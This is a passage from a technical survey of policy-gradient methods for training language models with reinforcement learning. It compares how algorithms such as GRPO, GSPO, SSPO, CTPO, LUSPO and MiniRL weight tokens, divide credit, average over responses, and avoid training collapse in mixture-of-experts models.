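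Score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin introduced in September 2026, removes drift by subtracting $\bar g(s_t)$ from every token's weighted gradient. In the example with the cap, a response with "so" contributes $0.96+0.064=1.024$ per unit of advantage, and a response with "thus" contributes $-0.178+0.064=-0.114$. Their average, weighted by their shares of 0.1 and 0.9, is zero. The subtraction also works without importance weights, because it does not require $f$ to have a particular form.

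An exact calculation needs the generator's probability for every word in the vocabulary at every position. For 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens, Marek and Ryabinin estimate that storing these probabilities would take about 20 terabytes. They instead store the probabilities of only the 128 most probable tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the trainer's probabilities. In their tests, this worked as well as the exact version and changed the running time by less than 1%.

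Marek and Ryabinin tested score centering on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with increasingly coarse arithmetic in the generator. With 8-bit numbers, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. At an intermediate setting, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and capped token weights reached 51%. At the coarsest setting, score centering reached 30%, capped weights 12%, and every other method less than 5%. The researchers deliberately made the mismatch between generator and trainer severe, because milder settings did not separate the best methods in short runs. The results are strong evidence that drift can cause instability, but score centering may help little when the generator and trainer are well matched.

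With very stale data, score centering worked best when combined with capped or masked weights. It removes the effect of the average reward, but the prefixes and continuations still come from the behaviour policy. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularized Score Centering* that score centering can still fail when the model moves far from that policy. To discourage this directly, they added a penalty on the KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions. Combining the penalty with score centering and capped weights gave the best final scores on all six of their tasks for AI agents, and improved on score centering by 14.3% on AppWorld, which tests tool use.

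## How credit is divided among the tokens of a response

A single wrong step can ruin an otherwise correct solution to a mathematics problem, but GRPO gives every token in the solution the same advantage. Its importance weights differ from token to token, but they measure only how much each token's probability has changed since the model wrote the response, not how much the token mattered to the result.

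### The unit of the advantage and the unit of the weight

An advantage says how much credit or blame a piece of text deserves, and a weight corrects for the age of the data. Each can apply to single tokens or to whole responses, which gives four combinations:

| | One weight per token | One weight per response |
|---|---|---|
| One advantage per response | GRPO | GSPO |
| Separate advantages within a response | PPO with a value network | GSPO-token |

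On fresh data every weight is 1, so GRPO and GSPO give all the tokens of a response equal credit. Comparing many responses can still show which tokens matter. If "so" and "thus" lead to the right answer equally often after some prefix, responses with either word have the same average advantage, and the updates favor neither word on average. If one algebraic substitution leads to success 80% of the time and its alternative 20% of the time, the average advantages differ and the better substitution gains probability. This comparison gives the right credit on average, but it is noisy because each response's advantage also depends on everything else sampled in that response.

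GSPO-token, the variant of GSPO that Zheng and colleagues designed for separate advantages, shows that the two units are independent. Min, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences*, write its weight as

$$s_{i,t}=\text{sg}[s_i]\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})}{\text{sg}[\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})]},$$

where sg marks a number that the software treats as a constant when it computes the gradient. The fraction always equals 1, so the weight has the value $s_i$ for every token, but each token has its own gradient term, which the trainer can multiply by its own advantage. Suppose an agent makes a good search and then writes a poor answer, and a grader gives the two parts advantages of 1 and −0.5. With $s_i=1.0002$, the search tokens get a factor of 1.0002 and the answer tokens −0.5001. The grader made the distinction, and the weight added nothing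 to it.

In GRPO, all the tokens of a response share one advantage. The token weights still make their updates unequal, but for reasons unrelated to how much each token contributed to the result. Min and colleagues describe these weights as fine-grained credit assignment that GSPO gives up, but that description fits PPO, where a value network estimates an advantage for each token.

### What token weights do to a shared advantage

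Wang, Liu and colleagues made this criticism in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (October 2025). They write GRPO's gradient as a weighted log-likelihood gradient, in which token $t$ of response $i$ has the coefficient $m_{i,t}w_{i,t}A_i$. The factor $m_{i,t}$ is 0 if clipping drops the token and 1 otherwise. The advantage $A_i$ is the same for every token in a response, so the coefficients differ only because of the importance weight $w_{i,t}$ and clipping.

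In a rewarded response, a token whose probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 gets a weight of 1.2, and one whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 gets 0.8. Training thus reinforces most strongly the tokens that have already become more probable. Wang and colleagues give the extreme example of a token that has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 and gets a weight of only 1/9. In a penalised response, a token that has become more probable gets a larger penalty, and one that has become less probable gets a smaller one. Wang and colleagues consider this weighting desirable for penalised responses, because it concentrates the update on tokens that have not yet moved in the intended direction. They consider it a mistake for rewarded responses, where it makes confident tokens even more confident.

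In an experiment on how much the weights matter, Qwen3-4B reached comparable final accuracy with ordinary GRPO and with all weights fixed at 1. Ordinary GRPO reached its peak slightly earlier and then stopped improving. With the weights fixed, the model's entropy fell more slowly and its responses became less repetitive. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. These results agree with the experiments by Yao and colleagues in which clipping mattered and the weights hardly did.

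Wang and colleagues' explanation for the difference is less convincing. They found that the average weight of a response was about 1.0004, and slightly higher for rewarded responses than for penalised ones, and they argue that this small advantage accumulates over many tokens and updates. But a weight of 1.0004 makes each update only 0.04% larger, no matter how many updates there are. The few tokens with weights far from 1 are a more likely cause.

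Their algorithm, ASPO (Asymmetric Importance Sampling Policy Optimization), inverts the weights in rewarded responses and leaves the weights in penalised responses unchanged. The token whose probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1 gets a weight of 9 instead of 1/9, before ASPO applies a soft limit to extreme values. Wang and colleagues report higher accuracy than GRPO-based methods in mathematics and programming, more stable training and a slower loss of entropy.

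The inverted weight no longer corrects for old data. After the prefix in question, the old model chose the token 90% of the time, while the current model would choose it 10% of the time. The weight of 1/9 corrects for this difference exactly, since $0.9\times1/9=0.1$. With the inverted weight of 9, the token counts as if it appeared $0.9\times9=8.1$ times per visit to the prefix, 81 times as often as it should. The token's probability may also have fallen for a good reason, since responses in which the token led to failure could have lowered it.

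What ASPO adds is a pull towards the older model. If every token in the old data has an advantage of 1, the average gradient after one prefix is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\mu(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\Big]=-\nabla_\theta\sum_a\frac{\mu(a)^2}{\pi_\theta(a)},$$

and the sum on the right is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies plus 1. Following this gradient therefore brings the current policy back towards the behaviour policy. In the earlier example, where "so" had risen from 10% to 20% with no effect on the reward, the average push on "so" is about −0.16 with inverted weights, stronger than the −0.10 without weights. Since older copies of the model usually have higher entropy, this pull could account for the slower loss of entropy without any better division of credit.

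### Two responses with the same opening

The opposite proposal is to give every token a weight that depends on the whole response. Mao and colleagues defend it with an example of two responses that share their first $t$ tokens and then diverge. The correct response has an advantage of 0.5, and the incorrect one has −0.5. They were equally probable under the old model, but the correct one is more probable under the current model. Because the current model is more likely to succeed after the shared tokens, Mao and colleagues argue that those tokens should become more probable.

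Suppose the full sequence weights are 1.4 for the correct response and 0.6 for the wrong one. Each token in the shared opening has some token weight $w$, which is the same in both responses because the token and everything before it are the same. Its two updates cancel:

$$0.5\,w-0.5\,w=0,\qquad\text{whereas}\qquad0.5\times1.4-0.5\times0.6=0.4$$

with the full weights. The argument is sound. It is another case of the value mismatch, and it applies equally to prefix weights that multiply only their own token's gradient.

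Whether the opening should gain probability depends on the alternatives. If responses with a different opening now have weights of 1.6 when correct and 0.4 when wrong, their total is 0.6, and the first opening should lose probability to the second. Full weights also handle this case correctly, because they apply to both sets of responses.

Mao and colleagues argue that the derivation of the token weight fails when all tokens share the final result, because it requires the advantage to depend only on the prefix and the token, and the final result also depends on later text. This objection is too strong, because the influence of later text averages out and the token-weighted gradient still follows the surrogate objective.

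The argument also offers little support for GSPO. If the two responses have 1,000 tokens each, GSPO takes the 1,000th root of their weights, which turns 1.4 and 0.6 into 1.00034 and 0.99949 and shrinks the net push on the opening from 0.4 to about 0.0004.

In Mao and colleagues' experiments on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the full weight with a fixed clipping range had a final average of 28.4%, compared with 26.4% for GRPO. On the 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO's average was one percentage point higher. If the full weight's better treatment of openings helps, the benefit was too small to outweigh the weight's noise and uneven clipping on the larger model.

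### Weights for parts of a response

Several algorithms look for a unit between the token and the response. SSPO, which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SSPO*, developed at the insurer Ping An's technology company, cuts each response at its blank lines. Every token in segment $j$ gets the geometric mean of that segment's $T_{i,j}$ token weights,

$$s_{i,j}=\Big(\prod_{t\in\text{segment }j}w_{i,t}\Big)^{1/T_{i,j}}.$$

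In SSPO, a single token weight of 1.5 raises the weight of a 100-token segment to about 1.004 if the other tokens have a weight of 1, and it doesn't affect other segments. In GSPO, it would raise the weight of a 1,000-token response to about 1.0004. Because SSPO weights each segment separately, clipping can discard one paragraph and keep the rest. SSPO also widens the clipping range for segments with high entropy, where the model was unsure, and narrows it for segments with low entropy.

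Yang and colleagues trained two mathematics models on 8,523 competition problems and averaged their scores on five tests. They added the two changes to GSPO one at a time:

| Model | GRPO | GSPO | GSPO with segment weights | SSPO, with entropy-based range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.01 | 44.42 | 45.54 | 46.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.15 | 53.75 | 53.99 | 56.00 |

On the larger model, the segment weights gained only 0.24 points. The entropy-based range gained 2.01, all of it from two small tests, where the model solved two more of 30 problems and four more of 83. Its scores on the other three tests fell slightly. Each figure is also the best of many checkpoints, chosen on the same tests. The position of the cuts mattered. On the smaller model, cutting at every full stop scored 43.71, worse than GSPO with no cuts.

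The GSPO runs here clipped almost nothing, whereas Zheng and colleagues saw much more clipping with their very narrow range. Some of SSPO's advantage may therefore come from clipping more than these GSPO runs did, regardless of the unit it uses.

HISPO, by Lai-Dang and Shin (2026), in *HISPO*, lets the model's uncertainty determine the segments. It smooths the entropy along the response, finds peaks in the top 40% of values, keeps peaks at least 64 tokens apart, and cuts there. Each segment $k$ has a geometric-mean weight as in SSPO and also a share $v_{i,k}$ of the response's advantage, which grows with the segment's average entropy $\bar H_{i,k}$. Leaving clipping aside, each of its tokens has the coefficient

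$$\frac{A_i}{G}\,s_{i,k}\,\frac{v_{i,k}}{T_{i,k}},\qquad v_{i,k}=\frac{e^{\bar H_{i,k}}}{\sum_\ell e^{\bar H_{i,\ell}}}.$$

HISPO thus changes the unit of the advantage as well as the unit of the weight. Its rule for dividing the advantage can give tokens in short segments much more credit than tokens in long ones. For example, if a response has a 50-token segment with average entropy 0.5 and a 450-token segment with average entropy 0.3, their shares are 55% and 45%, so a token in the short segment gets 11 times as much credit as one in the long segment. The difference in length contributes a factor of 9, and the difference in entropy a factor of only about 1.2.

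Lai-Dang and Shin trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 problems, updating only a small set of added parameters so that one consumer graphics card was enough. HISPO averaged 28.5% accuracy on six tests, and GSPO averaged 27.1%. When they sampled new answers from the same two trained models, the gap shrank to 0.25 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +2.0. HISPO's responses also grew from about 650 tokens to more than 1,100, while those of the other methods mostly stayed below 1,000. Lai-Dang and Shin write that their experiments do not establish whether the segments caused the gains, and propose a comparison with segments cut at random.

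### Mixing and generalising the two weights

DHPO, the algorithm of Min and colleagues, mixes the token weight with GSPO's weight:

$$m_{i,t}=\lambda_{i,t}\,w_{i,t}+(1-\lambda_{i,t})\,s_{i,t}.$$

One version of DHPO sets $\lambda$ to 0.5 everywhere. The other raises $\lambda$ where the current policy's entropy is high, so that uncertain tokens depend more on their own weights. DHPO clips the token-level and sequence-level weights separately, each to between 0.8 and 1.28, before mixing them.

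This range is very wide for GSPO's weight, since a 1,000-token response would have to become $1.28^{1000}$ times as probable to reach the upper limit. In practice, only the token part is ever clipped. Suppose a token in a rewarded response has a weight of 1.5, and $s_i$ is close to 1. GRPO would remove the token's gradient. In DHPO with equal mixing, clipping removes the gradient of the token part, but the sequence part still contributes a gradient with a factor of about 0.5. DHPO therefore acts partly as a gentler form of clipping, related to CISPO, which keeps such tokens with a capped weight.

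The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests, after training on 8,192 problems. GMPO is another algorithm that uses geometric means.

| Model | GRPO | GSPO | CISPO | GMPO | DHPO, equal mixing | DHPO, entropy-based mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 39.7 | 39.3 | 43.8 | 42.3 | 42.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 53.1 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 53.7 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 54.8 | 55.4 | 52.4 | 58.7 | 59.2 | 59.7 |

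DHPO beats GRPO and GSPO on all three models, though neither of its two ways of mixing the weights is best on every model. On the two smaller models, CISPO, which has no sequence weight, comes within a point of the better DHPO version. This suggests that keeping clipped tokens accounts for much of the gain there. But CISPO does worst on the mixture-of-experts model, so keeping clipped tokens is not enough to explain DHPO's gain on that model.

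Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hölder Policy Optimisation*, place the two weights in one family. The Hölder mean of order $p$ of a response's token weights is

$$\rho_{i,p}=\Big(\frac1{T_i}\sum_tw_{i,t}^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},$$

and its limit as $p$ approaches 0 is the geometric mean, which gives GSPO. At $p=1$ it is the ordinary average, whose gradient is GRPO's without clipping. For any $p$, the gradient divides the response's update among its tokens in the shares

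$$\frac{w_{i,t}^{\,p}}{\sum_kw_{i,k}^{\,p}}.$$

For a response of four tokens with weights of 2, 1, 1 and 0.5, the shares are:

| Order $p$ | Token with weight 2 | Each token with weight 1 | Token with weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 (GRPO) | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| 0 (GSPO) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| −1 | 11% | 22% | 44% |

A high $p$ concentrates the update on tokens that have become more probable, and a negative $p$ shifts it towards those that have become less probable. Setting $p = -1$ resembles ASPO's inversion, except that it also applies to penalised responses. Chen and colleagues argue that a high $p$ amplifies rare, decisive tokens but also adds noise. The claim about amplification assumes that a rise in probability marks a decisive token, but the formula does not ensure this.

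Their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggest that hard problems need a high $p$. The model answered each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME once, and got 11 right (36.7%) with $p=-1$ and 14 right (46.7%) with $p=3$. Another table in the same work gives 12 right (40.0%) for $p=-1$. On the easier MATH500 test, accuracy fell from 85.0% with $p=-1$ to 81.8% with $p=3$. Averaged over five tests, the fixed values of $p$ from −2 to 3 all scored between 50.5% and 52.6%.

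Lowering $p$ steadily from 2 to −2 during training gave 54.9%, compared with 51.2% for GRPO. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, a small model trained with $p$ going from 1 to −1 completed 93.8% of tasks, compared with 85.9% for GMPO and 72.8% for GRPO. This difference is large, but the methods differ in their clipping rules as well as in how they divide credit, because the Hölder method clips whole responses.

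### The prefix weight in practice

CTPO is the most direct test of the prefix weight. Zhang and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems, and in each attempt the model could write and run Python code in up to five rounds, within a limit of 8,000 tokens. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B on about 40,000 problems, with 512 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt, and kept all other settings the same for GRPO and GSPO.

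Because the spread of the prefix weight's logarithm grows with the square root of the position, a fixed clipping range from 0.5 to 5 affected almost no early tokens but up to 20% of late ones. CTPO therefore lets the range grow at the same rate as the spread:

$$e^{-0.025\sqrt t}\le\prod_{k\le t}w_k\le e^{0.05\sqrt t}.$$

The upper limit is 1.05 for the first token, about 1.65 for the 100th and about 4.9 for the 1,000th. With these limits, the clipped share stayed between roughly 5% and 10% at all positions.

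The tests were four sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GSPO | CTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.9 | 43.2 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.8 |

On the smaller model, CTPO scored highest on all four sets. On the larger model, GRPO scored highest on the HMMT problems, with 51.5% against 48.0%, and GSPO was slightly ahead on BRUMO.

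Zhang and colleagues then gave the 14-billion-parameter model prefix weights with a fixed range, and its average fell to 55.7%, almost the same as GSPO's 55.5%. The growing range therefore accounts for nearly all of CTPO's lead over GSPO, and the prefix weight alone adds little. Three quarters of the difference between the two ranges comes from the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, where the growing range raised the score from 55.5% to 65.0%. FSPO's range also grows as a square root, in its case of the response's length, and it too outperformed a fixed range. Together, the two results support matching the range to the spread of the weights more strongly than they support either method's choice of weight.

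CTPO's published objective also divides credit in a way that its theory does not intend. If the software differentiates the objective as written, including the earlier factors in each prefix weight, token $k$ receives the coefficient

$$\frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{t\ge k}\prod_{j\le t}w_{i,j}.$$

On fresh data this equals $A_i(T_i-k+1)/T_i$, so the first token of a 1,000-token response would get 1,000 times as much credit as the last. The extra terms belong in Siboni's equation, but when all tokens share one advantage, they favour early tokens for reasons unrelated to the reward. An implementation can avoid this by treating the weights as constants.

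### Averaging over tokens or over responses

Credit also depends on how the trainer combines the tokens' contributions into one number. GRPO averages them within each response and then averages the results across responses. DAPO adds up the contributions from all responses and divides by the total number of tokens. This choice changes the updates even on fresh data, when every importance weight is 1.

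Averaging over responses divides each response's gradient by its length. On fresh data, this is the same as running REINFORCE with the reward $A_i/T_i$. A correct answer with an advantage of 1 then gets a reward of 0.01 if it has 100 tokens and 0.001 if it has 1,000, while a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 or −0.001. Training therefore favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones, as *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, also explains. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a vision model has to find the objects in crowded images, and its response grows with the number of objects it reports. Early in training, short responses were more likely to have positive advantages, so averaging over responses pushed the model to report fewer objects. The remedy was Dr. GRPO, a variant that divides by a fixed constant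 instead of the response's length.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns of the opposite problem, that averaging over tokens favours long responses. Long responses do contribute more in total under that rule, but this is true whether they are rewarded or penalised. REINFORCE sums over the tokens of a response without dividing by its length, so averaging over tokens is close to the true gradient, and dividing the sum by a constant matches it.

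Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, raise another objection to averaging over tokens, which is that wrong answers dominate the update if they are longer than the correct ones. Their rule averages over the tokens of correct and wrong answers separately, then weights each average by the number of answers it covers. The table uses a group with two correct answers of 100 and 300 tokens, each with an advantage of 1, and two wrong answers of 600 and 1,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −1. It gives the size of each token's coefficient in thousandths, and the last column compares the totals for correct and wrong answers.

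| Rule | 100, correct | 300, correct | 600, wrong | 1,000, wrong | Correct : wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over responses | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 50 : 50 |
| Over tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 : 80 |
| Balanced | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 50 : 50 |

The 20 : 80 split matches the proportions in the true gradient of the expected reward, so it is not a bias by that standard, although Huang and colleagues call it one. The balanced rule departs from those proportions, but it may still make training steadier. Huang and colleagues trained two models on two datasets and averaged the results of six tests. At the end of training, the balanced rule had the highest accuracy in three of the four comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.1 points over the next best rule. Averaging over tokens, the default in the widely used training library verl, had the lowest accuracy in three of the four.

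GSPO divides by response length, as GRPO does. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from Meituan, introduces LUSPO, which cancels this division by multiplying each response's term in GSPO's objective by the response's length. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 37.3% with GSPO to 41.3% with LUSPO, and average response length rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens. On the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 59.2% to 76.3%, and average response length rose from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens.

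Liu and colleagues also trained a vision-language model whose responses grew longer with GRPO but steadily shorter with GSPO. They attribute the shortening to clipping, because GSPO with a higher upper limit discards more penalised responses than rewarded ones, and division by length favours the short responses among the rewarded ones that remain. When harder mathematics problems were added to the training data, GSPO's responses no longer became shorter, though LUSPO still scored 45.9% on average against GSPO's 43.6%.

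Comparisons of importance weights can easily mix in this second choice, whether to average over tokens or over responses. Yang and colleagues mention LPO, a sentence-level method that another team used on a model with a trillion parameters. LPO has nearly the same weights as SSPO but averages over tokens, while SSPO averages over responses. Mao and colleagues write their objective as an average over responses, but their published settings specify an average over tokens. If their GSPO runs used the same setting, long responses counted for more in those runs than in Zheng and colleagues' original algorithm.

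## Why some training runs collapse

Changing the weight or the averaging rule usually moves test scores by a few points. In some runs, however, the model improves for hundreds of updates, then loses most of its ability and does not recover. Zheng and colleagues designed GSPO because they blamed such failures on token-level weights. Later experiments point more strongly to how far the current policy differs from the behaviour policy, and to whether the training rule corrects or limits that difference.

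### The signs of collapse

In their December 2025 experiments, Zheng and colleagues monitored the reward, test scores, the model's entropy, and the KL divergence between the probabilities that the two engines compute from the same parameters. In a stable run, test scores rise steadily, and the entropy and KL divergence change smoothly. In a collapse, the reward falls, the entropy changes abruptly, and the KL divergence often grows sharply at the same time.

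Entropy can rise or fall when a run collapses. It dropped sharply in one of Zheng and colleagues' failed runs. In a failed run by Hu and colleagues, it rose from 0.37 to 5.6, which is like going from choosing among 1.4 equally likely tokens to choosing among 270. The average training reward in that run fell from 0.18 to 0.01.

Response length can signal a collapse earlier than reward does. *Beyond Precision* (2026) lowers the learning rate when average length surges. In another run by Hu and colleagues, the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3% within about 150 updates, while the reward fell only from 0.430 to 0.403. They still judged the run untrainable. The collapse was caused by the averaging rule rather than the importance weights. Wrong answers were longer than correct ones, so averaging over tokens let them dominate the update.

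*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tests whether growing engine mismatch causes collapse or is only a symptom, by comparing ordinary training with a setup in which both engines give identical probabilities. Small numerical disagreements were enough to cause collapse on their own. *Beyond Precision* finds that the mismatch grows during training, along with the gradient noise, and that a lower learning rate suppresses it. Together the results suggest a feedback loop in which mismatch distorts the updates, and the distorted updates move the model to a region where the engines disagree more.

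### Why changed routes make token weights jump

Mixture-of-experts models are especially prone to this problem. In each layer of such a model, a small component called a router scores many sub-networks, the experts, and sends the token through the $k$ with the highest scores. If $h$ is the layer's input, $W$ the router's parameters and $E_j$ the $j$-th expert, the output is

$$o=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k}\rho_j\,E_j(h),\qquad \rho=\text{softmax}(hW).$$

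The router's scores change smoothly with the parameters, but the set of selected experts can change abruptly. If the last expert in the top $k$ has a score of 0.101 and the next has 0.100, a tiny update or a rounding difference between engines can reverse their order and send the token through a different expert. If the model gives the next token a probability of 0.5 with the original expert and 0.3 with the new one, the token weight drops from 1 to 0.6 although the parameters have hardly changed.

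Such changes are common. Zheng and colleagues saw about 10% of the active experts change after one update in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a 48-layer model. *PR²* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the end of a GRPO run with two updates per batch, a router in the same model chose exactly the same set of experts as when the route was recorded in 76.9% of cases. A token passes through 48 routers, so on average its route differed in about 11 layers. These differences also affect later tokens, because the model computes each token from stored results for earlier tokens, which depend on the routes those tokens took.

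Zheng and colleagues argue that GSPO tolerates routing changes because the likelihood of a whole response does not fluctuate drastically. This is true only after length normalisation. If routing changes randomly shift each token's log-probability by about 0.1, a one-standard-deviation shift over 1,000 tokens changes the full sequence weight by a factor of 24, but GSPO's weight by only 0.3%.

### GRPO, GSPO and Routing Replay

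Before GSPO, Zheng and colleagues handled the problem with Routing Replay. The trainer records which experts the old policy used for each token and makes the current policy use them again, so both probabilities in the token weight come from the same experts. This takes extra memory and communication and restricts which experts the model can use during the update.

The July 2025 comparison of GRPO and GSPO started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and used four updates per batch. GRPO needed Routing Replay to converge normally, while GSPO didn't need it and learned faster. The tests were the 2024 AIME and two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces.

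Zheng and colleagues often could not rescue a GRPO run once it had collapsed. They tried returning to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), tuning the clipping ranges, allowing longer responses and changing the training problems. The model may already have been damaged at that checkpoint, before the reward fell, or it may have been sound and then collapsed again from the same cause. Their report does not establish which happened.

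Dong and colleagues compared the methods independently, starting from the base model. The scores are averages over four sets of competition problems:

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GRPO with Routing Replay | GSPO | GRPO with PR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7 | 37.6 | 35.8 | 46.8 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 33.2 | 36.5 | 46.2 |
| 8 | 30.3 | 33.7 | 33.2 | 41.9 |

GSPO beat GRPO with replay only at four updates per batch, the setting Zheng and colleagues used. In ordinary replay, stored routes go out of date as training changes the router. PR² (Predictive Routing Replay) adds a small predictor to each router to estimate which experts the router will select after the coming updates, and stores those experts instead. The share of complete matches rose from 88.8% with ordinary replay to between 91.3% and 92.2% with PR².

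GRPO with PR² still uses token weights, yet it outscored GSPO by 9 to 11 points on the Qwen model. Its lead on two other mixture-of-experts models ranged from 0.3 to 12.3 points. Even so, the Qwen result is hard to explain if token weights are inherently unsuitable for such models.

### The MiniRL experiments

Zheng and colleagues' December study is the most detailed test of what keeps token-level training stable. Its algorithm, MiniRL, is REINFORCE with a group baseline, token weights and clipping:

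$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}M_t\;\text{sg}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big]\,A\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

MiniRL's weight for each token is the staleness factor times the engine mismatch factor, capped at 5. The factor $M_t$ depends only on staleness. It is 0, which drops the token, if the staleness factor is above 1.27 in a rewarded response or below 0.8 in a penalised one, and it is 1 otherwise. The token from the first section has a mismatch factor of 1.1 and a staleness factor of 1.25, so MiniRL keeps it and weights it by 1.375. A clipping rule applied to the whole weight would have dropped it. MiniRL does not divide by the length of the response or by the standard deviation of the rewards.

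The experiments again used a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with 4,096 mathematics problems and responses of up to 32,768 tokens. Each update used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 problems. In the stress test, the generating engine used 8-bit numbers and the training engine used 16-bit numbers. Evaluation used 90 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. Each update took five to six GPU hours, and the whole study took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

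With one update per batch, where the weight corrects only the mismatch between the training and inference engines, MiniRL was stable and scored highest. Dividing each response's loss term by its length kept training stable but lowered the scores. The VESPO run that collapsed with length normalisation had normalised the weight instead of the loss. Removing the weight from MiniRL made training collapse quickly and entropy drop sharply.

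Several updates per batch add staleness, and here the study compared two forms of Routing Replay:

| | Vanilla Routing Replay | Rollout Routing Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the stored experts | training engine, with the old parameters | generating engine |
| Effect on staleness | removes the part due to routing | removes the part due to routing |
| Effect on engine mismatch | none | removes the part due to routing |
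| First update on a batch | uses the model's own routes | may force different routes |

Both forms of replay can optimize a different model from the one that will be used. This happens whenever the stored experts differ from those the router would now choose, because the finished model uses its router's own choices. Rollout replay has this drawback from the first update, and vanilla replay only from the second.

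With two and four updates per batch, training collapsed early if Zheng and colleagues left out either clipping or replay. Vanilla replay worked better with two updates. Rollout replay worked better with four and eight, where training with vanilla replay reached a slightly lower peak and then became unstable. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the bias of rollout replay outweighs its benefit when the data are nearly fresh, but that the benefit outweighs the bias as the data become staler. All the stable configurations reached similar peak scores.

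Rollout replay reduced the measured mismatch but brought no gain with one update per batch. It also did not prevent the collapse when the importance weight was missing, so even the smaller mismatch was harmful if nothing corrected it. The drift that Marek and Ryabinin described is a plausible mechanism, because it pushes the model in the same direction at every update and so does not average out.

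The speed of the collapse may be specific to this setup. Marek and Ryabinin's own short run with 8-bit generation and no correction remained stable. In Shen and colleagues' tests of engine mismatch on the same base model, GRPO without any remedy levelled off at a training reward of about 0.60 and did not collapse. Adding capped weights or Routing Replay raised that level. VESPO without a remedy matched GRPO with replay, and VESPO with replay did best.

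### Why other experiments could do without the weights

In experiments by Yao and colleagues, GRPO trained just as well without importance weights. This is compatible with the MiniRL result because the two studies dealt with different mismatches. The table lists the remaining controls on the mismatch in each experiment and includes a similar test by Hu and colleagues.

| Experiment | Difference between policies | Removed | Still in place | Outcome |
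|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | staleness | token weights | clipping | stable |
| Zheng and colleagues, one update per batch | engine mismatch | token weights | nothing effective | rapid collapse |
| Zheng and colleagues, two or four updates | both | clipping | capped token weights and replay | early collapse |
| Hu and colleagues, household tasks | both | token weights and a filter on responses | nothing | success at update 40 fell from 81% to 35% |

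Clipping can slow the growth of staleness, but engine mismatch exists before the first update and is not included in the staleness factor being clipped. The importance weight is therefore the only protection against this mismatch unless engineers remove the numerical difference between the engines.

The explanation is incomplete because Yao and colleagues did not measure engine mismatch, which their software probably had. They trained smaller models without mixture-of-experts layers on shorter tasks, so the mismatch may have been too small to do harm. A direct test would train one model without the importance weight at several controlled levels of each difference.

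### Training on much older responses

Studies with longer delays test token-level and sequence-level weights under harder conditions. Shen and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch from 4 to 64, with 256 responses per update and 1,500 updates in every run. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. SAPO smoothly limits each token weight, and VESPO does the same to the full sequence weight.

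| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0 | 59.9 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 51.7 | 70.0 |
| 16 | 51.1 | 58.3 | 50.5 | 67.3 |
| 32 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 20.9 | 64.5 |
| 64 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 16.5 | 61.8 |

These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so a run can score well and still collapse. GSPO's highest score, 59.9, comes from a run that collapsed at about update 1,200, after its responses suddenly grew to more than 3,000 tokens. Like the stable runs of Zheng and colleagues, that run made four updates per batch and used GSPO's published clipping range. Weighting whole responses therefore does not guarantee stability.

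VESPO's reward curves were nearly the same at every level of staleness. VESPO suppresses responses whose probability has changed a lot, which limits how much mismatch affects the update. But it could not recover the lost information, and its accuracy still fell by eight points between 8 and 64 updates per batch.

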